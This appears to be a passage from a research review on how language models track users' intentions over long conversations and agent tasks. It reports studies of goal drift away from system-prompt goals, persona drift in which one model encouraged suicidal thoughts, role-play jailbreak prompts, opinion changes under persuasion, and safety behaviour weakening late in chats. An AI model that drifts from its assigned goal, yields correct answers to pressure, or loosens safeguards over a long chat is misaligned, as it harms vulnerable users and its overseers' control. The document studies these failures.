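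It is unknown whether chat models make this correction for a user's requests. The closest evidence comes from tests of how they combine reports about facts. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models strongly discount exact repetitions, but the student's requests are all worded differently, so their wording doesn't identify them as repeats. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which models did not always use information about a report's origin or reliability, even when they recognised it. A model might therefore correctly infer that the student is tired and still count every request in full.

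The second correction concerns what the opening message predicted. Suppose the student had written, "I want hints only. I'll get tired and start asking you to fix my sentences." The assistant should then expect requests for rewording even from a student who still wants hints, so the ratio for each request falls close to 1. At a ratio of 1.02, the odds that the student still wants hints are 45 to 1 after forty requests, and they don't drop below even until the 233rd.

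Such a prediction is weaker than a self-binding request because the user isn't asking the assistant to refuse anything, only telling it how to interpret later messages. It therefore avoids the worries about holding a competent adult to an old wish. It also applies only to what the user mentioned, so the assistant should still give full weight to an unforeseen change, such as a new deadline.

The student's opening message asked for hints on an essay. Someone who asks for hints expects to get stuck, so a few questions about wording were predictable from the start. The assistant also influenced the student by going beyond hints, which makes requests after turn 12 weaker evidence that the student wants finished text than they would otherwise have been. A model that also treats its own replies as examples of what the student wants gives these requests more weight instead of less. It in effect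 counts each exchange twice, once for the request and once for the answer, and will switch to finished text too early.

### Written wishes and observed choices

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people put into words, and revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to a learner who keeps asking for direct answers when hints might teach them more. It leaves open which preference an assistant should follow. One consideration is which better predicts what the person will choose later.

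Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used lotteries to compare explicit statements with accumulated cues. They analysed data from 267 adults in the United States, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The participants then wrote a prompt describing their preferences for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 similar choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose for them, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

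Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 65% of a person's later choices with no information about the person, 71% from their prompt, and 74% from their earlier choices. Two earlier choices were enough to match the prompt unless they were easy ones, between lotteries of obviously different value, which raised accuracy only to 68%.

The prompts seem to have done worse because people left things out, not because words can't express such preferences. When Claude wrote the prompts after seeing the same 13 choices, accuracy rose to 73%. Its prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People were also poor judges of which source described them better. Among those for whom the choice of agent made a difference, 56% handed the decision to the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

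For 25% of the lottery pairs, the choices and the prompt led Claude to opposite predictions. When given both, Claude sided with the prompt in 67% of these conflicts. GPT-5.4 had conflicts in 28% of pairs and sided with the prompt in 49% of them. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference reflects how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, but they did not test this.

The published figures also allow an estimate of which source was more accurate when the two disagreed. Each pair has only two options, so exactly one source is right in each conflict. For overall accuracy to be 74% and 71%, the choices must have been right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts and the prompt in about 44%, so Claude leaned towards the slightly less accurate source, the prompt.

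This is only indirect evidence about dialogue. Success in the experiment means predicting what people choose later, which favours evidence from earlier choices of the same kind. If someone wrote "stop me from taking silly risks" and then took some, the prompt would look inaccurate. In the essay chat, the student's opening message is partly a request not to be given whatever they ask for next, so predicting the next request correctly doesn't settle whether to grant it. Ellis and Huang leave for future work the cases where stated and revealed preferences diverge because people put too much weight on the present.

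The lottery choices were also clearer evidence than a student's requests. Participants made the choices before any agent had acted for them, so the agent could not have influenced those choices, and they fully understood the question each choice settled. A request such as "can you make this flow?" has neither advantage. In both cases, though, a short statement of preference usually leaves a good deal out. When the student's requests fill in something the opening message didn't cover, such as whether hints may include sample phrases, the assistant has good reason to learn from them.

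### Goals that drift in long tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, often with little supervision, so it can build up a long record of its own behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over the following simulated quarters, the agent received news reports and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit. None of these messages contained an instruction to change the goal, so they were cues rather than revisions.

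The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

GD = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ_b is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks suited to its goal in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share in the test run. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score is 0.2. Negative values count as zero.

When the system prompt simply stated the goal, the four models tested had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only", reduced drift significantly in every case, much as higher starting odds for that goal would.

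In the harder test, the agent first pursued profit as a means of serving its environmental goal later, then had to notice that this phase was over and switch to the environmental goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, even with the emphatic prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Most of the drift came from inaction, as agents bought the right new stocks but didn't sell the old ones.

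To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the system prompt could not explain the original result. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's own replies and tool use with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that models copy patterns more readily deep in the context window. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't buy or sell anything, so the test scores it as drifting even though it hasn't adopted the competing goal.

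In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal and 30 steps of pressure, the newer models showed only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and asked them to take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

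The newer models had therefore become better at not starting a wrong pattern, but they were still susceptible to one that had already started. In a chat, this might happen when a product switches to a weaker model partway through. The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. All the inherited runs in the main pressure test continued the same transcript, so the exact ranking of models may not hold elsewhere.

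Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite error. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal and let it continue. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With reasoning switched on, Claude usually changed course. This was a harder test than an ordinary revision because no message had announced the change, but it shows that a model's record of past behaviour can preserve an outdated goal as well as undermine a current one.

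## Revised and rejected requests

In that test, the model received no notice that its goal had changed. Users normally announce a change, and uptake is the share of cases in which the model then follows it. Users also suggest changes and then drop them. This leaves the active intent unchanged, so a model that acts on a dropped suggestion has failed at retention, although the mistake can look like following the latest message too readily.

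Current models can handle simple replacements. In the fifty-turn tests by Canaverde and colleagues, models followed a new constraint about as well as the original one, at least at first. Errors are more common when the change is part of a larger task, or when the user takes more than one message to state a decision.

### Early tests of corrections

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Exploring Conversational Adaptability*, tested now-outdated models. They inserted a correction after one of the user's requests in each of 8,001 conversations about trains, hotels, restaurants and sights. In one, the user asks for a college to visit, then asks for a park instead. At the end, the user asks the model what type of attraction they are interested in.

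When the correction opened with a phrase such as "in fact" but did not mention a mistake, GPT-3.5 gave the corrected answer in 72.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 66.5%. When the user also said that the earlier request was a mistake, the figures rose to 80.1% and 76.0%. These clearer corrections were followed by a scripted assistant reply confirming the update, which may have helped as much as the wording. The difference was larger for brief corrections. GPT-3.5 followed ones like "In fact, park" only 50.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% when they also mentioned the mistake. Chen and Huang suggest that GPT-4 did worse because its training against malicious users made it harder to redirect, but they did not test this.

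### Conversations built backwards from a finished task

Remembering a correction is easier than carrying out a task that depends on it. To test the harder skill, Tack and colleagues start with a problem that fits in one message and has a known answer, then construct a conversation that could have led up to it. One such problem is to name an ancient village, given that it belongs to a historic landmark dating from A.D. 1350, and given the length of the landmark's trail and its distance from Santa Fe's airport.

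A language model separates the question from its three clues. It then invents a wrong value for one clue, such as A.D. 1400, which the user will state and later correct. It also invents a related question that the user might have asked earlier, such as how long the landmark's trail is. A scheduling program spreads the questions, clues and corrections over several turns. It puts each wrong value before its correction, and it lets the user move to a new question only after stating everything the current one needs. By the last turn, the user's intent matches the original problem, so the original answer and scoring still apply.

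The invented details could change the answer, so the researchers had GPT 5.1 solve the final problem with and without the details added for earlier questions, and generally discarded a conversation if the answers differed. The method scores only the last reply, so a model can mishandle a change halfway through without penalty if it recovers by the end.

The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy on 200 school math problems, 100 database queries, 100 search questions and 50 software repairs.

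| Conversation | Math | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

The fall in math is the largest of the four, while the software result fell by only three tasks out of 50. Revisions alone lowered no score by much, and the software score rose slightly. Switches were the hardest change in math and database queries, but not in search, where GPT 5.5 lost 19 points when the user revealed clues gradually and only three when the user switched tasks. Tack and colleagues nevertheless describe switches as consistently the hardest change.

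Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero on software repairs after six changes. Several models, including GPT 5.1, ran out of the 100 tool calls allowed per turn. DeepSeek V3.2's score did not drop, but the researchers had given it 200 calls. The zeros are therefore poor evidence about whether a model understood what the user wanted.

In one test, GPT 5.1 had to describe the user's current intent after each turn of a math conversation. It was right 96% of the time when the user made two revisions, but only 82% of the time when the user switched tasks twice. A revision requires the model to replace one value, while a switch requires it to work out which earlier details carry over to the new task, without the user repeating them. Some of the errors after a switch therefore come from losing details that still apply.

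A model can answer incorrectly even when it is given the user's current intent. Restating the full current intent at every turn raised GPT 5.5's database score with two switches from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored from a single message. Adding reasoning did not solve the problem either. After all six changes, GPT 5.1 scored 82% on math with reasoning and 83% without it.

### Proposals that users accept or reject

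The user in these conversations always means what they say, even when they later correct it. Chen and colleagues also tested proposals that are never adopted. They again used a simulated user, with 414 tasks from Laban and Hayashi's experiments covering math, programming, database queries and calls to software tools.

One task asks how much a chef spent on onions. The user gives the goal, then says that the chef bought 4 bags, that each weighs 50 pounds, and that a pound costs $1.50. After the message about the 4 bags, the researchers insert one of three exchanges or nothing at all:

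| Condition | What the user adds | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300 |
| Neutral | two questions about why the number of bags matters | $300 |
| Accepted | suggests 2 bags, then says "Let it change as proposed" | 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150 |
| Rejected | suggests 2 bags, then says "Ignore that revision" | $300 |

The user then supplies the weight and price as before. The neutral questions never mention a number, so they can't introduce a rival value.

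In single-turn controls that stated each task directly, eight models averaged 91.7% on the original tasks and 90.9% on the revised ones, so the revised tasks are barely harder. Revealing the original tasks piece by piece, with nothing inserted, reduced the average to 55.4%. Accuracy fell below this baseline by 4.43 points with neutral questions, 5.55 with an accepted proposal and 8.06 with a rejected one.

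Some of the loss attributed to a proposal might come simply from having another exchange. Compared with the neutral condition, acceptance cost 1.12 points and rejection 3.63. But these averages conceal large differences between types of task, which appear when the published results for the eight models are averaged separately:

| Task | Original | Neutral | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
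| Math | 64.1% | 62.0% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| Programming | 74.8% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| Database queries | 38.7% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 31.8% |
| Tool calls | 45.6% | 41.5% | 41.8% | 40.9% |

A rejected proposal did clearly more damage than a neutral exchange in math and database queries, but slightly less in programming. The only change in the programming tasks was to the required name of a function, which may be easier to track than a number used in several calculations.

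The effect of a rejected proposal also varied widely between models. Over all 414 tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, lost about 19 points after a rejected proposal, while GPT-5.6-Luna lost about nine and Claude Sonnet 5 about three.

The error also occurs without a conversation. When a single message contained the whole task, the proposal and its rejection, average accuracy was 7.52 points lower than when the message contained only the task. When the proposal was accepted, accuracy was 5.74 points lower than when the message stated the revised task directly. These drops are about as large in points as those in conversation, but they are proportionally smaller because single-message accuracy started much higher. The model has trouble separating what the user considered from what they decided even when there are no earlier turns to recall.

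### What the wrong answers contain

If models treat rejected ideas as instructions, those ideas should appear in their answers. Chen and colleagues examined 748 cases from ten models in which the answer was right in the original conversation but wrong after a rejected proposal. The rejected content appeared in 446 of these new errors (59.63%). Among the 649 new errors after an accepted proposal, 30.97% contained the requirement that the user had replaced.

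Models can apply a change that the user rejected or miss one that the user accepted. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 a task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and calculated that Jairus earned $8 more than Jenny instead of $6. In another problem, the user accepted an increase in Greta's car payment from 20% to 21% of her paycheck. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 20% and got $720 left over instead of $696.

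The percentages are weaker evidence than these examples. An automatic check searched each response, including explanations and code comments, so a reply that mentioned the rejected value only to dismiss it would count. It would help to know how often correct replies mention the same value. Some of the errors are also due to chance. After a rejection, 748 answers became wrong, but the published scores imply that about 345 others became right, so many answers evidently change between conversations for reasons unrelated to the proposal.

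Further rejections reduce accuracy further, but the first causes most of the loss. The researchers repeated the experiment with up to four proposals about the same requirement, all of which the user rejected. For four open models, which they also used to test a training method, average accuracy fell from 47.6% with no proposals to 32.2% after one and 26.8% after four. The first rejection therefore accounts for about 15 points of the total 20.77-point loss. Four rounds of neutral questions reduced accuracy by 8.13 points. Three of these models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the 20.77-point loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy a leading model would lose.

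### Whether extra turns do harm by themselves

The loss from neutral questions seems to conflict with a control run by Tack and colleagues. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on math problems in four-turn conversations with one reveal, one revision and one switch. Adding three turns that repeated earlier messages left accuracy at 87.5%, a difference of one problem in 200. Replacing the repeats with three more changes lowered accuracy to 82.0%. They conclude that changes in intent, rather than the number of turns, cause the drop in accuracy.

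The added turns had different content. A repeated message restates the user's requirement, which may even reinforce it. A neutral question about the onions mentions the number of bags without stating it, and asks the assistant for an explanation that then becomes part of the transcript. The assistant gives that explanation before the user has supplied the weight and price, so the model has another chance to guess at missing facts and then rely on its guess, a behavior that Laban and Hayashi had already observed. Neither experiment tests this account directly.

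The conflict is also smaller when the tasks are similar. Both groups took their math problems from the same collection, and on those problems neutral questions lowered the eight models' scores by an average of only two points. Neutral questions lowered scores most in programming, by 12 points, mostly because of three models. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% and Gemma 4 from 76% to 54%, while GPT-5.6-Luna lost one point. The three largest drops in programming account for more than half of the total loss from neutral questions across all models and tasks.

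Extra turns were harmless in the repeated-turn control, which covered one model on one kind of task, but those in the neutral condition did harm. *When Users Change Their Minds* also found that turns in which the user merely confirmed the request did little harm. A direct comparison would insert repeats, confirmations and questions into the same conversations with the same models.

In the conversations built by Tack and colleagues, the user corrects a detail by stating the new value in full. Chen and colleagues deliberately kept the value out of the message that accepts or rejects a proposal, so the model has to combine "Let it change as proposed" with an earlier suggestion. This difference may be one reason why revisions hurt GPT 5.5's performance so little, although the models and conversations differ too. A student who considers letting the assistant write the conclusion and then decides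 against it would probably do better to write "hints only for the conclusion too" than "no, leave it".

### Different histories with the same outcome

If a model correctly works out what the user wants, it shouldn't matter how the user arrived there. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *SpecPath*. They took five changes developers had made to public projects and wrote several request histories for each, all ending with the same requirements.

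One task concerns a program that looks up secrets, such as passwords. The program must report an error if a required secret is missing, but return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing. In the direct version of the conversation history, the user states both rules once. In another, the user first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it. In others, the user repeats the rules, splits them between messages, or makes a temporary request and then cancels it. The agent sees the complete history before it starts work, so it has no earlier code or replies of its own to correct.

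Averaged over the five tasks, agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct history and 78.7% with the four alternatives. They did slightly better when the user had replaced a request (81.1%) or cancelled one (80.3%) than when the user had stated everything once. Five tasks are too few to show that revisions help or to rule out that they moderately reduce success.

Wu and colleagues put more weight on a comparison of runs matched by task, model and agent software. In 100 matched sets, the agent succeeded with the direct history and all the other runs had valid scores. In 35 of these sets, the agent failed with at least one of the other four histories. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stable average can hide failures caused by the way a request developed.

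An agent has four chances to fail in each set, and agents don't always produce the same code from the same request. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time regardless of history would fail at least one of four further attempts in 34% of sets (1 − 0.9⁴), so chance alone could explain the observed 35%. There is also no sign that revisions were the problem. Simple repetition led to 19 failures, more than cancellation (13), splitting the request (11) or replacement (8). Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separate runs vary and do not attribute the failures to revisions as such. Running the direct request five times in each set would show how many failures to expect when the history doesn't change.

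### Following a change without losing the rest

A model can follow every new request and still disappoint the user by discarding earlier ones. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the onion test, measures how well models follow new requests and keep to earlier ones when planning travel. It had 18 models plan trips over 153 conversations containing 570 user messages. The user might add a child to the party, change the budget or report that rain is forecast, and the model then has to revise a minute-by-minute itinerary. The model's instructions include an explicit rule that earlier requirements remain active unless the user cancels, replaces or relaxes them.

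At each turn t, the test calculates two scores:

Fₜ = new or revised requirements met at turn t / all new or revised requirements at turn t

Iₜ = earlier requirements still met at turn t / all earlier requirements still in force at turn t

The F score corresponds roughly to uptake and the I score to retention. The I score excludes requirements the user has withdrawn, so a model gets no credit for still meeting them. Besides stated intentions, both scores cover preferences inferred from a traveller's profile and conditions such as bad weather.

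| Model | New requirements met | Earlier requirements kept | Correct type of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Hy3-preview | 67% | 76% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 55% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 58% | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46% | 25% | 69% |

The last column matters because the model must first decide whether to produce a plan, ask a question or explain that no plan is possible. A model that asks an unnecessary question seems to lose credit on the other two measures too. The scores still show different kinds of failure. Hy3-preview was better at keeping earlier requirements than at meeting new ones, while Qwen3.6-35B met almost half of the new requirements but kept only a quarter of the earlier ones.

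Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, usually identified that a change required a new plan. When weather, traffic or closures disrupted a trip, it gave the right type of response about 90% of the time. But the revised plans met only 60% of the new requirements and 77% of the earlier ones. In conversations where the user's own needs changed repeatedly, it had kept 71% of earlier requirements by the fourth turn.

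Chen and colleagues interpret that decline partly as forgetting. The task may also become more difficult, because a plan with a child, a lower budget and a required restaurant is harder to construct than one with only the restaurant. A change can also break an earlier requirement indirectly, for example if a cheaper train arrives after the restaurant closes. Trip+ has no single-turn control, so it can't distinguish losing track of the traveller's requirements from failing to fit them all into the itinerary.

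## Changes in the assistant's own persona, beliefs and safety behaviour

An assistant can keep track of everything a user has asked for and still answer differently late in a chat because the assistant itself has changed. The change may be in its persona (the character the model presents), the opinions it states, or its safety behaviour (how reliably it declines harmful requests and responds well to people at risk). Any of these changes can look as if the model has lost track of the user's intention. They can prevent the assistant from following a request made early in the chat, but they can also happen while it does exactly what the user asked.

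| What changes | A case that defeats an early wish | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A student asks for a strict tutor, and the tutor turns into an admiring friend who praises every draft | The tutor becomes chattier but still gives only hints |
| Stated opinion | The student asks for honest objections to the thesis, and the assistant comes to agree with it and stops objecting | The student's evidence changes the assistant's reading of the novel, and the assistant goes on giving hints |
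| Safety behaviour | Someone recovering from an eating disorder asks for no talk of calories, and the assistant later supplies a diet plan | A user asks for dangerous instructions throughout, and the assistant eventually provides them |

In the last example, the user's aim never changes, and the assistant follows it more closely as the chat goes on. A test that only counted how often a model follows stated intentions would record this failure as an improvement.

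### The default character inside a model

Chat models can play many characters, but training gives them a default one, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Activations are lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer, and each list can again be pictured as an arrow.

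The researchers drew up 275 roles, such as reviewer, tutor, ghost and bard, with five system prompts for each. In every role, the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. A model judge sorted out the replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for replies that the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

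v = mean activation of the default assistant − mean activation of the other roles

A reply's position on this axis is the projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's activation and v is the direction of the axis. A high value means that the model is close to its default character, and a low value means that it is closer to characters such as ghosts and bards.

The difference between two averages can be calculated whether or not it means anything, so the researchers tested the axis in two ways. First, they used a standard statistical method to find the main direction in which the roles differ, without labelling which end was the assistant. That direction was similar to the axis in all three models, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. Second, they changed the activations and found that behaviour changed too. When they pushed Qwen away from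 the assistant end and told it that it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said that it was a language model from Alibaba.

### Conversations that move the persona

Lu and colleagues studied persona drift, a change in the character a model presents over a conversation, by having three other models play the user. They generated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics. The tested models moved only slightly during coding and writing help, staying within the assistant's range, but moved far from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

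The essay chat is writing help, and requests for editing and refinement were among the messages that kept models in their default character, so persona drift is unlikely to explain the finished paragraph at turn 60. A model can break the hints rule while in its default character, because polishing someone's prose is ordinary assistant behaviour.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, which seems to matter more than the model's previous position. In a regression on about 15,000 user messages, the content of a message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. If position does depend mainly on the latest message, a model that has drifted should return once the user asks something practical, and in one of their example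 conversations it did.

The regression pooled all four subjects, which weakens it as evidence. Much of the variation it explains may come from differences between subjects, such as coding questions and confessions, and users tend to stay on one subject for many turns. Adding the model's previous position to the regression would show whether the earlier conversation improves the prediction.

Distance from the default assistant character is also only loosely related to harm. Qwen was more likely to answer a harmful question in the second turn when the first turn had moved it away from that character, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel.

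### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues then limited how far a model could move. Their method, activation capping, changes the activation at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is scaled to length one and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of replies, which is about the default assistant's usual position. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

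Without the cap, 1,100 prompts that use an assigned character to obtain harmful answers succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% and left scores for instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence roughly unchanged.

These exchanges were short. For long chats, the evidence is a handful of example conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, Llama gradually became a simulated user's special companion and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. With the cap, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The three models are also much less capable than the leading ones, and none reasoned before answering.

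A cap keeps the model near the character its developer chose, which may not be the one the user asked for. A user who opens a chat by asking the model to play a melancholy ghost has stated an intention, and in Llama the ghost is among the roles farthest from the assistant. Capped Qwen would still take on an assigned role, but none of the four benchmarks measured how well a capped model plays one.

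### Personas that disappear when a session resumes

An assistant can also lose its persona for a reason unrelated to the conversation. In February 2026 a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting on Discord by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it could send messages there. It had previously received a series of automatic "heartbeat" messages, which periodically prompt an agent to check for tasks.

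Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetition caused the failure, much as the many-shot effect would suggest. But the failure never occurred in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident. The cause was in the software around the model, which put the persona, a description of Paul, in the system prompt when a session started. Whenever the session resumed, the software kept the whole conversation but left out that description.

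In Fraile Navarro's next comparison, none of the 20 sessions that received the persona at every turn failed, while 37 of the 40 that received it only at the start did. All ten sessions with one heartbeat failed, and 15 heartbeats produced no more failures than one. When a conversation with a person, rich in references to Paul, replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 sessions lost the persona. The earlier conversation could therefore maintain the persona for a while, but not reliably. Restoring the system prompt brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

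Correcting the agent worked less well. After the user contradicted the agent, 13 of the 37 failed sessions returned to normal conversation. In a larger follow-up, only 1 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul when asked who was speaking, compared with all 17 agents whose prompt had stayed in place. Fraile Navarro revised the scoring scheme behind these counts after the raters disagreed, but the original scheme gave almost the same result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

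Whether a user's early wishes survive such a fault depends on where they are stored. A student's request for "hints only" would remain in the history if it was typed into the chat, but would disappear along with the persona if the product kept it as a standing instruction in the system prompt. Some of the failed agents also treated the user's message as part of somebody else's conversation and did nothing, so no wish could be met. Others kept helping under the wrong name, and a user who cared only about the task would have lost nothing. The experiments cover one model and one persona, so the failure rates may not apply elsewhere.

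Developers sometimes change the assistant on purpose. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system may switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switching happens message by message and is temporary. A user who asked for warm, informal replies may lose that tone even though neither model has drifted.

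### Opinions that shift under argument and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured opinions by asking a model a question, giving it something to do, and asking again. They counted a shift when the answer changed, for example from supporting a statement to opposing it. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied an opinion, to see whether behaviour changed along with the answers.

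In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion test, only one of them tried to change the other's mind. Both used moral dilemmas and questions about whether to answer a risky request, and the researchers favoured items on which the two models disagreed. In two further activities without persuasion, the model either read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures or researched them itself, and then answered questions on political issues. The table shows the percentage of stated opinions that changed. The persuasion column is for a persuader that relied on facts.

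| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

GPT-5's 54.7% comes from debates in which an opponent was trying to win, although the abstract attributes it to ten rounds of "discussion". Reading shifted the same model's answers far less, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The debates and the reading used different questions, and a model's views on abortion or gun control may be harder to change than its answer to an unfamiliar dilemma. None of the four activities was a neutral chat, so the table doesn't show how many answers would have changed anyway.

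Stated opinions changed in the first few rounds of persuasion and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The two didn't always match, and after a debate Claude changed 25% of its stated opinions but 40% of its choices of action. A user who checks for changes by asking the assistant what it thinks could therefore miss some of them.

A change of opinion may be the right response to a good argument, and it is hard to tell with moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. Medical exam questions do. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models a choice between the right answer and one wrong one. If a model chose correctly, the user suggested another wrong answer, then another, and each time asked whether the model wanted to stick or switch. A model passed only if it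 kept the right answer throughout. In a second version, the right answer was "none of the above". These are percentages for one of the three sets of questions, from Indian medical entrance exams:

| Model | All options in one message | Right answer kept | "None of the above" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 70.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 68.8 | 63.6 | 45.7 |
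| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.8 | 56.7 | 29.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.3 | 13.4 | 12.1 |

Averaged over all 17 models, the score on this exam fell by 17 points when the options were presented one at a time. Three Qwen 3 models account for much of that fall, and without them the average is about 10 points. These three kept the right answer 13% to 14% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from a coin toss at each of three decisions, and they switched to right and wrong suggestions about equally often. They may have misunderstood the stick-or-switch question rather than given in to the user.

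GPT-5.2 rarely abandoned a correct answer, but it kept to "none of the above" in fewer than half of cases. Guo and colleagues report that its score on these abstentions fell by 21 to 35 points across the three sets. However, the baseline column for abstentions repeats each model's ordinary accuracy scores, so the figures compare abstaining in a conversation with answering correctly in a single message. They can't separate the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of abstaining. Several large models abstained no better than chance even when they saw all the options together.

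Still, GPT-5.2's agreement depended partly on whether the answer was right. After it had correctly rejected one wrong answer, it accepted the right one 89% of the time and another wrong one 21% of the time.

Suppose a patient asks for a frank assessment and then wonders aloud about three other illnesses. The patient has not asked the assistant to adopt the third as its diagnosis. If the assistant does so, it may still retain the request, but it can no longer give a frank assessment. The patient's worries are like proposals that users mention but never adopt, except that here the model changes its assessment of the facts.

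### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged, without giving measurements, that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

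*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so failures should be less common in ordinary use. On a broader set of difficult self-harm conversations, an October update raised the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards from 77% to 91%.

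It isn't clear whether the 95% refers to replies or to whole conversations, and the difference is large. If each reply had an independent 95% chance of being safe, a conversation with 20 such replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply.

OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5.1 adds that tests of this kind are "typically very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models". The tested model therefore starts with a transcript in which the assistant has already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to make a test hard, but a failure could be caused by the length of the chat, the bad examples in it, or both.

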